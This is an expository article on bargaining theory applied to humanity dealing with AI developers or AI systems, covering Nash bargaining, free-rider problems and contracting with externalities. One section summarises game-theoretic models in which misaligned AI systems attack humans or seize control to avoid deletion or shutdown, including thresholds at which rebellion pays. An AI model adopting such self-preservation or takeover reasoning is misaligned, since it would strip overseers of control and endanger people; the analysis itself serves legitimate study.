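# Many-to-one bargaining: how to model humanity when it bargains with an AI system or its developer

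## Bargaining theory and the problem of a party with many members

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement when they all want to agree but prefer different terms. Most of its models have two players, such as a buyer and a seller. Decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fit that pattern badly. One side may be a single developer, the company that builds and deploys an AI system, or an AI system with goals of its own. The other side is the about eight billion people who will live with the result, and no organisation acts for them all. They are an extreme case of a dispersed party, which is a side made up of many people with differing preferences and, by default, no way to bind one another. What such a party can expect from a bargain, and whether it can bargain at all, depends heavily on how one models it.

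This section uses "bargaining" in a broad sense. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one where two or more players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how to do so. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, counts any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation and diplomacy. The parties in that model also announce what they will do if bargaining fails, which can include starting a conflict. In this broad sense, suing a developer and threatening to regulate it are both bargaining moves.

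### The Nash bargaining solution

A two-player bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible payoffs and a disagreement point. The feasible payoffs are all the pairs (x₁, x₂) that the players could reach by some agreement. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach none. The surplus is the amount by which an agreement raises their combined payoffs above d₁ + d₂.

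Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not model offers and counter-offers. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other feasible agreement may be better for both players; if the problem looks the same from both sides, they gain equally; and striking out agreements that the players would not have chosen anyway changes nothing. The answer also may not depend on the units of either player's utility scale, since those units are arbitrary. Exactly one outcome passes, the one that maximises

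(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂),

the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, so proportional changes in those gains matter more than absolute ones. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. Under the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. This reduces Bill's gain by a seventh, from 14 to 12, but raises Jack's by a quarter, from 4 to 5, so the product rises from 56 to 60.

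Suppose two players split 1 unit of money, and without agreement the first gets d, which is less than 1, while the second gets 0. If the first takes x, the product of gains is (x − d)(1 − x). This is largest at x = (1 + d)/2, where its slope, 1 + d − 2x, is zero. With d = 0 they split evenly, and with d = 0.4 the first player gets 0.7 and the second 0.3. Each player receives their disagreement payoff plus half of the 1 − d surplus, so raising the first player's disagreement payoff by 0.1 raises their share by 0.05.

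*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky 1986) models the haggling itself. Two players alternate offers under some pressure to settle, either impatience or the risk that talks break down. As that pressure becomes negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided the modeller picks the right disagreement point. Nash's conditions extend to any number of players, but as Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, no model of the haggling has become standard for more than two. Under the extended solution, two equal players each get half and three each get a third, so merging or dividing players changes everyone's share.

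### Disagreement points and outside options

An outside option is what a player or group can secure by leaving the negotiation. It is easily confused with the disagreement payoff, which can lead to the wrong price. In Muthoo's example, Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so if they are equally patient they settle at £60,000. Now another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer of £59,000. Treating that offer as her disagreement payoff in Nash's formula gives a price of £64,500, halfway between £59,000 and £70,000. Muthoo argues that the price stays at £60,000, because Mohan knows Aruna would not give up £60,000 to take £59,000 and can ignore the threat. The outside offer changes the price only if it is above £60,000, and then Mohan only has to match it.

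In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the older practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs against the prediction that they matter only to someone who would really leave. The prediction held up well, but Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, finds equilibria that violate it when the option is worth nearly as much as the whole deal.

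The distinction matters in practice for the public's side of an AI bargain. In a dispute over a chatbot's price, a person has the outside option of no longer using it. Nobody can opt out of a risk that the whole world shares, so in a dispute over such a risk, what matters is what happens to people if there is no agreement.

When a side has many members, groups of them can also leave together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's solution to that case. They still subtract individual disagreement payoffs, but they use a coalition's outside option only to rule out agreements that all the coalition's members could improve on by leaving together.

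### What the two-player model assumes about a player

Nash listed trade between two states and negotiation between an employer and a union as bargaining problems, and Muthoo's "player" can be a firm, a political party or a country. So the unitary-actor assumption, the choice to model a population as one player with one payoff and one set of moves, is as old as the theory. Nash was open about some of his idealisations: two highly rational individuals, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's tastes. Four further properties come with the word "individual":

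- one set of preferences, so that a single number can stand for how well the player does;
- one procedure for deciding, so that an offer gets a yes or a no;
- the power to commit, so that a promise or a threat is worth something;
- full exposure to the result, so that whoever accepts a deal also bears its costs.

A company has workable versions of these. It has a board, officers who can sign, courts that hold it to its contracts, and accounts in which profits and losses land. (Its exposure is incomplete, since a bankrupt company leaves harm unpaid for.)

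The world's population has no ready-made joint ranking of outcomes, because its members rank them differently. Someone with an incurable illness may want AI research to go faster, while a neighbour may want it to stop. There is also no body that could receive a developer's offer on behalf of humanity. Governments decide for parts of the population under very different rules, some of which give ordinary people no say.

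Humanity's inability to commit may be its greatest disadvantage in bargaining. Muthoo, following Schelling, describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2 an hour. If that loss would be bad enough for the leaders, the employer gives in. The tactic requires someone who would suffer for backing down. When someone declares that humanity will never accept some risk, there is no such person, and any number of people can accept the risk without breaking a promise of their own.

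Exposure is the partial exception. Humanity as a whole bears the results of whatever it agrees to, but the people who agree may not be the ones affected. A deal between a developer and one group can harm people who had no part in it. Economists call this an externality, and it can't arise within a single player.

### Why large groups neglect their common interests

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward for taking part. He argued that this is true even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

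Suppose a $100 contribution produces $1,000 of benefit, spread evenly over a group of n people. The group as a whole always gains, but the contributor gains only if 1,000/n is more than 100, which means a group of nine or fewer. In a town of 10,000 she gets back ten cents, and in a world of eight billion about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. She does better to free ride, keeping her money and enjoying whatever the others pay for, and the others have the same incentive. This holds only if the benefit is a public good, in Olson's sense of one that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of the group once others have it.

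As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a small subset becomes less likely to gain enough to pay for the good alone, and the cost of organising rises. Olson's favourite evidence was taxation. No major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions, even though patriotism, a common culture and the need for law and order all give people reasons to contribute.

David Hume had the idea two centuries earlier, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the whole project collapses if he fails in his part. Each is pivotal, meaning that his choice changes whether the project goes ahead. In a group of a thousand, nobody is pivotal, and each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The encyclopedia calls it a fallacy of composition to infer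 from "the group would gain" that "each member has reason to contribute". A modeller who treats a population as one player builds that inference into the model.

Olson's argument does not always hold, since people contribute to large causes more often than strict self-interest would suggest. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that size alone does not determine which groups stay inactive, because politics, technology and culture also matter. Olson conceded in a 1971 appendix that unorganised voters get something, because politicians want their votes. Also, when people vote on whether everybody must pay, nobody can free ride on the outcome. Olson's argument is strongest for voluntary effort by people with no institution behind them, which is close to the situation of a world public facing a developer.

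AI safety resembles a public good in two ways, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Protection against a dangerous system extends beyond whoever paid for it, and one country's safety does not use up another's. Because the company that takes precautions bears the costs while the benefits go everywhere, companies and states have reason to under-invest and rely on others. Individuals have even more reason to do so, since one person's letter or donation makes no visible difference to how safely anyone trains a model. The analogy is limited, however, because computing power, funding and specialists are ordinary scarce goods that their owners can withhold, and a country may keep secret a safety technique that also makes systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state might gain enough from safety to provide some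 of it alone, the case Olson called a "privileged group".

People may also want different levels of safety. Olson observed in the same appendix that different tastes in private goods cause no conflict, because each person can buy a different mix, but everyone within reach of a public good must accept roughly the same amount of it. The patient who wants faster research and the neighbour who wants it stopped will both get the same pace of AI development.

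Enforceable contracts can solve the problem for two players, but Vohra and Ray show that they may fail with three. Suppose three identical countries each choose an amount z of pollution control. Each country's benefit equals the total amount chosen, and its own contribution costs it z³/3. If all three act alone, each chooses z = 1 and ends up with about 2.67. Under a treaty among all three, each chooses √3 and ends up with 3.46. But a country that stays out while the other two cooperate at √2 each gets 1 + 2√2 − 1/3, or about 3.50. The other two get only 2.89 each, but this is still more than the 2.67 they would get without their pact, so the country outside can count on them to keep it. To keep all three in, the treaty would have to give them 10.49 in total, but it generates only 10.39. The treaty therefore fails over a shortfall of about one per cent, even though the countries can sign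 binding agreements and pay one another freely. The result depends on the set-up. In another of their examples, three firms in a research race do stay together, by dividing the proceeds unequally.

### The consent threshold and the two kinds of counterpart

Often a developer needs only people's permission, not their money or effort, or needs nothing from them at all. The consent threshold is the number k of n people who must agree before the developer can act. In his 1950 model, Nash assumed that neither player can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. For a population, law and institutions set k, which can be anywhere from zero to n.

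At k = n every person has a veto. Olson considered a similar scheme, in which a group gets its public good only if every member pledges to contribute. Because every member could then hold out for a bribe, he saw no likelihood that the group would get the good. At k = 0 the developer can go ahead without anyone's consent, and the public's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the developer does so. If that is a loss of 0.4, and the developer's own disagreement payoff is 0, the formula for splitting 1 gives the public (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the developer 0.7. The developer gets the larger share because it can harm the public without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to cover such threats.

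For thresholds in between, a person is pivotal only if exactly k − 1 of the others agree. With five people, a threshold of three, and each of the others equally likely to agree or refuse, that happens with probability 6/16, or 0.375. With a million and one people and a threshold of just over half, the probability is about 0.0008, and it falls much further if opinion leans either way. One person's refusal then achieves almost nothing, for the same reason that Olson's $100 did.

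It also matters whether the other side is a developer or an AI system. A developer is a company subject to some country's law, so courts can enforce a contract against it and regulators can fine it. It also needs staff and customers. An AI system with goals of its own may have no property to seize and no licence to lose. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might bargain over computing power, compensation for their labour, and commitments not to sabotage the work of aligning AI with human intentions, among other things. Such systems might also commit in ways that people cannot, for instance by adopting a decision procedure that others can inspect. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights if refused. DiGiovanni's model has two AI systems bargaining, so it does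 not show how people would fare against one. But a dispersed party cannot bind itself even to a simple refusal, so it would start at a disadvantage. This disadvantage is easy to miss in formal games of human–AI conflict that model humanity as a single player.

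## Models that treat humanity as a single player

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask which laws would make violent conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI) less likely. They define AGI as AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans of their own. They use what they believe is the first formal game between humans and AGI, which has two players, "humans" and "AIs".

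### The game

The AI systems in the game are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want. They are also moderately powerful, in that humans cannot reliably control them but could defeat them in a war. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at will. The owner has good reason to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. A system that foresees this has a reason to attack humans first.

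Each player either attacks or ignores the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. For humans, this includes shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI systems. In each cell below, the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

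If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, so attacking is their dominant strategy. The same is true for the AIs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

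Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker takes over resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does. In bargaining terms, war is the disagreement point, and peace would add a surplus of 4,000.

The players cannot secure that surplus by signing a peace treaty, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AIs would not work either, since they already expect humans to delete them. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted. With the payoffs above, this can work, because humans can exploit the AIs and keep 3,500 while the AIs get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. But if a one-sided attack brings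 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and the AIs would know that.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each side earns 3 per round of trade. After 1,667 rounds, each has more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring, so trading becomes the best reply when the other side trades.

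However, the best reply to an attack is still an attack, so war is one of the game's two equilibria, meaning pairs of moves in which neither player gains by changing only its own move. In this kind of game, called a stag hunt or an assurance game, each side cooperates if it is confident enough that the other will. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, would help create that confidence.

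The peaceful equilibrium requires very patient players. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the usual assumption that players value later gains less, and remark that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With their numbers, though, more rounds are not always enough. If each round is worth δ times the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A player who discounts by 0.1 per cent per round would rather attack, however long trade could continue. Larger gains per trade would relax this condition, and the numbers are only schematic. The players also must not know in advance which round is the last, because in that round they have no future trade to lose by attacking.

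### Who the "humans" are

Salib and Goldstein defend the single human player by pointing out that conflict models treat a nation-state as one player with one set of moves and payoffs. The standard theory of war does this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the version that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things both sides want, so two rational states should prefer to divide what is at stake roughly according to their strength. They fight mainly because they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to AI and humanity and argues that both problems are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

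One weakness of the analogy with states is that humanity has no government to sign treaties or command an army. Salib and Goldstein rely on law to partly fill this role. Judges, police and soldiers mostly follow the law as it stands, so it can coordinate millions of people on one move without anyone negotiating on their behalf. That is a reasonable account of how humans might act together, but law does not give them a common payoff.

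It also leaves the first move to a company. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity's actions towards an AI system begin with its owner's decisions. They add that the company keeps the benefits of a shutdown while others bear most of the risk, because the system might retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company, possibly all of humanity.

The single-player assumption may be more accurate for the AI than for humanity. Salib and Goldstein note that a million copies of one system, if they have identical goals and can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker. The first AGI might also draw investment away from any others.

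This affects how much room there is to bargain. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 per cent of the resources to each side, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. But suppose whoever decides for the humans can pass the destruction on to other people. War is then worth 50 per cent to that person and still 40 per cent to the AI, which leaves only 10 per cent to bargain over.

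Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, goes further and reduces humanity's behaviour to one number, the probability p that humans shut the AI system down in any given period. The system earns 1 per period while it runs, and values each period at γ times the one before. If it stays obedient, it can expect

1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Seizing control always succeeds in this model and carries a one-time loss of C, so the system gets γ/(1 − γ) − C if it does so. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, obedience is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the system seizes control if C is less than about 49.

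Saklakov leaves cases with several human groups to future work, but the formula gives an idea of their effect. Suppose ten governments each independently have a 1 per cent chance per period of shutting the system down. The combined probability is about 9.6 per cent, so obedience is worth less than 10 and the system rebels at any cost below about 89. A single authority could make rebellion less likely by promising restraint, but a promise from one of ten governments hardly helps.

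### Dividing the human payoff

A 2025 extension of Salib and Goldstein's game keeps the two players but assumes that their economies already depend on each other, which lowers the payoffs from war. If the dependence is moderate, the AIs still get more from attacking peaceful humans (4,000) than from keeping the peace (3,500), and war remains the only equilibrium. If the dependence is deep, because the AIs need people to maintain and expand their data centres, the payoffs are as follows, again with the humans' payoff first.

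| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 500, 500 | 2,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 |

This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, even without contract rights. Humans do better to keep the peace if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80 per cent, and the AIs do better to keep it if they think the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that Totschnig also arrived at an assurance game in 2025, by arguing that humanity and AGI could each eliminate the other and that cooperation would bring greater benefits than dominance.

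Now suppose a company makes the humans' move and receives only part of the humans' payoff. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Humanity's total | Company | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides attack | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Only humans attack | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Only AIs attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peace | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, the company gets 100 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. If they do not, it gets 1,500 by attacking and 1,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is now the company's dominant strategy. The AIs can work this out, so they attack too, because 500 is better than 0. Peace is no longer an equilibrium, although humanity's total payoffs are unchanged. The rest of humanity ends up with 400 instead of 3,000, and the company gets 100 instead of 1,000.

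Peace is worth twice as much to humanity as a one-sided attack, so the company will keep the peace only if its share of the value of peace is at least half its share of the gains from attacking. Here the shares are 25 and 75 per cent, so the condition fails. A fine of more than 500 for attacking would restore the peaceful equilibrium. So would a payment of slightly more than 500 to the company for keeping the peace, made by everyone else, who would still have almost 2,500 left. But somebody must have the authority to impose the fine, and a payment from billions of people runs into Olson's free-rider problem.

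A company can also make the opposite mistake and go on running a profitable system that humanity as a whole would be better off shutting down, because the company keeps the profits while most of the danger falls on others. Neither mistake can occur in a model with a single human player.

The 2025 extension also has a version in which an AI company replaces humanity as a player. A peaceful equilibrium exists while the AI system depends on the company for hardware and maintenance, but disappears once the system can manage without the company. This version is more realistic about who makes the decision, but it includes no payoffs for people outside the company.

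### A regulator for the public, and a public without moves

A regulator can also stand in for the public. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the regulator first announces minimum safety levels. A developer of a general-purpose AI model then bargains over how to split the revenue with a specialist firm that adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

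Suppose the firms split the revenue equally and every constant in the model is 1. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns about 0.19. Now suppose the regulator sets a weak rule that requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.38. The developer can then add nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.38 anyway to sell the product. Safety drops from 0.5 to 0.38, the specialist's profit falls to about 0.05, and the developer earns slightly more than before because it saves its costs. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule of this kind backfires for any split that gives both firms some of the revenue.

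Rules for both firms can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as without regulation. The firms need regulation to commit them to this outcome, because the developer knows that the specialist, which moves last, would gain by adding less than it had promised.

So the regulator has the power that a dispersed party lacks, but the source of that power is not part of the model. The safety levels are set outside the game, and the regulator has no payoff, so nobody can lobby it or offer it anything. In the simplest version, safety brings in revenue, so the firms already have a reason to provide some of it. The model leaves out harm to people who are not customers.

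The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) does the reverse and gives humanity payoffs but no moves. Two players, which could be companies or countries, either cooperate on safety or race to build AGI. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for player A, player B and humanity, in that order.

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
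| **A races** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

Racing is the dominant strategy for both players, and it leads to humanity's worst outcome. The post contrasts this with overfishing, where cooperation eventually becomes the best outcome for the players as well, because none of them can earn anything once the fish are gone. It suggests that the players could escape the race if they came to believe that a racer would probably lose control of what it builds. Winning would then no longer be their best outcome, and the game would move towards a stag hunt.

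The third number, humanity's payoff, shows the conflict of interest clearly but doesn't affect the outcome, since the two players would race whatever its value. This is a fair model of a public whose consent threshold is zero and who cannot sue, vote or strike. It is too pessimistic for a public with any of those powers. It also assumes that everyone in the public ranks the outcomes the same way.

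### When one agent can stand for many

Economists have studied a similar question for decades, mostly in connection with consumers. A representative agent is a fictitious single decision-maker whose choices are meant to match those of a whole population. The economist W. M. Gorman (1953), in *Community Preference Fields*, worked out when a group's total demand for goods depends only on prices and the group's total income, as a single consumer's would. At given prices, each person's demand for a good has to take the form

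xᵢ = aᵢ + b·mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the person's income. The constant aᵢ can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. In other words, all of them must spend an extra dollar in the same way.

This is a demanding condition. If one person spends 50 cents of each extra dollar on AI services and another spends 10 cents, moving $100 from the second to the first raises their combined spending on AI services by $40. Their total income has not changed, so a representative agent would spend the same as before.

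Similarly, in bargaining, if everyone's payoff rises one for one with money and people can compensate each other freely, any outcome with a larger total can be made better for every member of the group, so it makes sense for the group to pursue the total. In the divided game above, the payment of slightly more than 500 would make the outcome with the larger total better for everyone. The argument fails if nobody can organise the payments or if money cannot compensate for the loss, as with death.

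Alan Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, criticized the use of representative agents in economics, arguing that a population of rational people need not behave like one rational person. Even if a representative agent makes the same choices as the population now, it may respond differently when a policy changes. It can also be a bad guide to what people want, because it can prefer one situation to another when everyone in the population has the opposite preference.

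Kirman's point about policy changes is a particular problem for models of bargaining, because a developer can choose its offer. Suppose it offers the public the same sum as before but divides it differently. A representative agent who cares only about the total would see no difference between the two offers, but the new division may win over a majority of real people when the old one did not.

A different justification for using a single payoff comes from John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi was concerned with how to evaluate outcomes for a society, so his theorem does not depend on how people spend their money. He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that society's ranking works in the same way. He also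 assumed that if every member is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. It follows that society's utility, apart from an arbitrary constant, is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

The assumption about indifference means that W can depend only on the members' utilities. Under expected utility, each member and society value an even gamble between two prospects at the midpoint of the two prospects' utilities. So when every member's utility is at the midpoint of its two values, W must be at the midpoint of its own two values. A weighted sum has this property, but a product, for example, does not.

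The theorem supports writing humanity's welfare as a single number, provided that one is willing to choose the weights. It does not supply them. The units of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, as they were in Nash's theory, so the weights have to come from a judgement about how one person's gains compare with another's. (Nor does the theorem conflict with Arrow's theorem on voting, because Harsanyi takes one set of preferences as given, while Arrow asked for a rule that works for all of them.)

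The theorem also doesn't predict what a population will do. Even if W is a good measure of humanity's welfare, a company following its own payoff could start a war that lowers W.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities, which is a serious limitation here because much of the disagreement about AI is about how likely various outcomes are. Suppose a deal with a developer can turn out in two ways. In the first, Ana gains 10 and Ben loses 20. In the second, Ana loses 20 and Ben gains 10. Ana is 90 per cent sure of the first and Ben is 90 per cent sure of the second, so each expects to gain 7 and both want the deal. But they lose a combined 10 either way, so a planner who gave them equal weight would turn the deal down.

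### The case for the simplification

Treating humanity as one player does no harm if whoever decides has the same preferences over outcomes as humanity as a whole. If the company in the divided game received 25 per cent of humanity's payoff in every outcome, it would get 125, 500, 0 and 1,000, and would choose exactly as humanity would. The company's preferences are also fairly close to humanity's when a disaster would kill everyone, since its owners and staff would die too. But those who stand to profit most may still accept a greater risk of such a disaster than other people would.

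Treating humanity as a single player also keeps a model small enough to serve its purpose. Salib and Goldstein could compare legal regimes with four pairs of payoffs. A game with companies, governments and several publics would need many more, and nobody knows what most of them are. The small game makes it easier to follow and criticise their argument that a right not to be deleted is fragile, while trade can make peace worthwhile.

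Finally, the single-player game provides a benchmark for how much humanity could gain from being able to act as one. In the version with deep economic dependence, a united humanity can get 4,000 if both sides trust each other enough. With the invented shares and a company in charge, humanity gets 500. The most it could gain in that example is therefore 3,500.

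## One developer making separate deals with many people

A developer that needs people's consent can make a separate offer to each person or community instead of bargaining with humanity as a whole. Each recipient then decides alone. When one party's deal also affects the others, economists call this contracting with externalities.

Suppose a developer needs the consent of two out of three communities, A, B and C, for a project. The project would earn the developer 24 and harm each community by 10, whether or not that community signed. The total harm of 30 exceeds the developer's earnings, so the four parties together do better without the project.

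If each community expects the other two to sign, it expects the project to go ahead with or without its own signature. It would lose 10 even if it refused, so it signs for almost nothing. The developer keeps nearly 24, and the three communities together lose 30.

The communities may avoid this trap, because the same tiny offers allow another equilibrium in which only A signs. One signature does no harm, and B and C each refuse because their signature would be the second. The developer then has to offer more. If it offers A and B slightly more than 10 each, both will sign whatever they expect the others to do. The developer keeps about 4, and C loses 10 without compensation.

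If the three communities decide jointly whether to consent, the developer must compensate all of them. That would cost 30, which is more than the project earns, so the project stops, which is efficient.

More generally, suppose a project costs each of n communities h, and the developer needs k of them to consent. Buying those k signatures costs kh, while the total harm is nh. Any project that earns more than kh but less than nh is profitable for the developer but a net loss for the developer and the communities combined.

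### Segal's model

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) gives a general model of such deals. A principal, here the developer, makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to N agents, here the communities. The list x gives each agent's trade with the principal, with xᵢ = 0 if agent i refuses. Agent i gets uᵢ(x) minus a payment tᵢ to the principal, where tᵢ is negative if the principal pays the agent. The principal gets f(x) plus all the payments. Because uᵢ depends on the whole list x, each deal can affect everyone.

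Suppose that everyone can see all the offers and the principal cannot change them. An agent who refuses while the others accept gets uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ stands for the others' trades. The principal has no reason to leave an agent with more than this, so its profit is

f(x) + Σuᵢ(x) − Σuᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ),

the total gain for all parties minus the sum of what the agents would get by refusing. The principal therefore profits from creating value, but also from making refusal worse. For the three communities, the formula gives these results.

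| Communities that sign | Total gain | Sum of payoffs from refusing | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | −6 | −10 | 4 |
| Three | −6 | −30 | 24 |

The third signature adds nothing to the project, but it is worth 20 to the developer because no single community can then stop the project by refusing.

Segal proves that, under conditions that hold in most applications, the principal makes too many deals if the deals harm people who refuse, and too few if the deals benefit those people. If the deals don't affect people who refuse, the outcome is efficient. Segal's examples of too many deals include voters who sell their votes to someone with a harmful policy, and workers who agree not to join a union.

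The developer can do better still with offers that depend on everyone's replies. Under the scheme that Segal finds optimal, each community would pay the developer 10 to leave the project unbuilt. If one refused, the developer would build it with the advance consent of the other two. Each community would lose 10 whether it paid or refused, so all three pay. The developer collects 30 without building anything. This outcome is efficient, but the communities are as badly off as in the worst case above.

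### Offers that the others cannot see

Developers often negotiate in confidence. If each agent sees only its own offer, what it will accept depends on what it believes about the others' offers. Segal assumes "passive beliefs", meaning that an agent that gets an unexpected offer still believes the others got the offers it had expected them to get.

When the principal makes separate deals, it can no longer assure one agent of how it will treat the next. Suppose a developer sells computing capacity to two rival firms, whose product costs nothing else to make and sells at a price of 1 minus the total quantity. The three companies' joint profit is highest, at 0.25, if each firm buys 0.25. But once one firm has bought 0.25, the developer and the other firm maximize their combined profit if the other firm buys 0.375, because the first firm bears part of the loss from the lower price. Both firms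 foresee this and pay the developer less. In equilibrium, each firm buys a third, and joint profit falls to about 0.22.

For the three communities, the better outcome is no longer an equilibrium if offers are secret. Suppose everyone expects the developer to pay A and B 10 each. The developer could save about 10 by secretly replacing B with C, which would sign for almost nothing because it believes the project is going ahead anyway. Leaving aside randomised choices, similar deviations rule out every outcome except the one in which all three sign for almost nothing. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, prove more generally that, under passive beliefs, offers that divide a group by paying some members more cannot be part of an equilibrium if they are private, although they sometimes can if they are public.

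Secrecy can also help. Segal finds that when deals harm outsiders and become more attractive as more people sign, private offers lead to fewer deals than public offers do. Passive beliefs are only one assumption about how people interpret a surprising offer. *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities* (Segal and Whinston, 2003) derives limits on the possible outcomes without restricting beliefs in this way.

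### Divide and conquer

In Segal's 1999 model, the principal chooses which equilibrium the agents play. A more cautious principal wants offers that work even if the agents settle on the equilibrium it likes least. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) gives an example with two people. Joining a project costs a person 2 if she joins alone and 1 if both join. If the principal offers each slightly more than 1, both may join, but both may also stay out. To rule that out, the principal offers one of them 2, so that she joins whatever the other does. The other then needs only 1. The principal pays 3 in total instead of 2.

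In this strategy, called divide and conquer, the principal offers different terms to different members of a group so that enough of them accept. In a larger group, the principal puts people in an order and pays each one just enough that she would join even if only those before her had joined, so identical people get unequal offers.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies the effects of banning the principal from offering different contracts to different agents, or from steering them to its preferred equilibrium. Each ban reduces the number of deals if agents are keener to sign when others sign, but has little or no effect if they are less keen. Both bans typically reduce inefficiency. In Halac's example, equal treatment raises the cost from 3 to 4, because both people must get 2, so a project worth 3.5 would no longer go ahead.

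A rule requiring equal treatment could also protect the three communities. To be sure of two signatures, the developer would have to offer each of them 10, or 30 in total, and the project would stop. But the rule doesn't protect them if each community expects the others to sign, because they will then accept equal offers of almost nothing.

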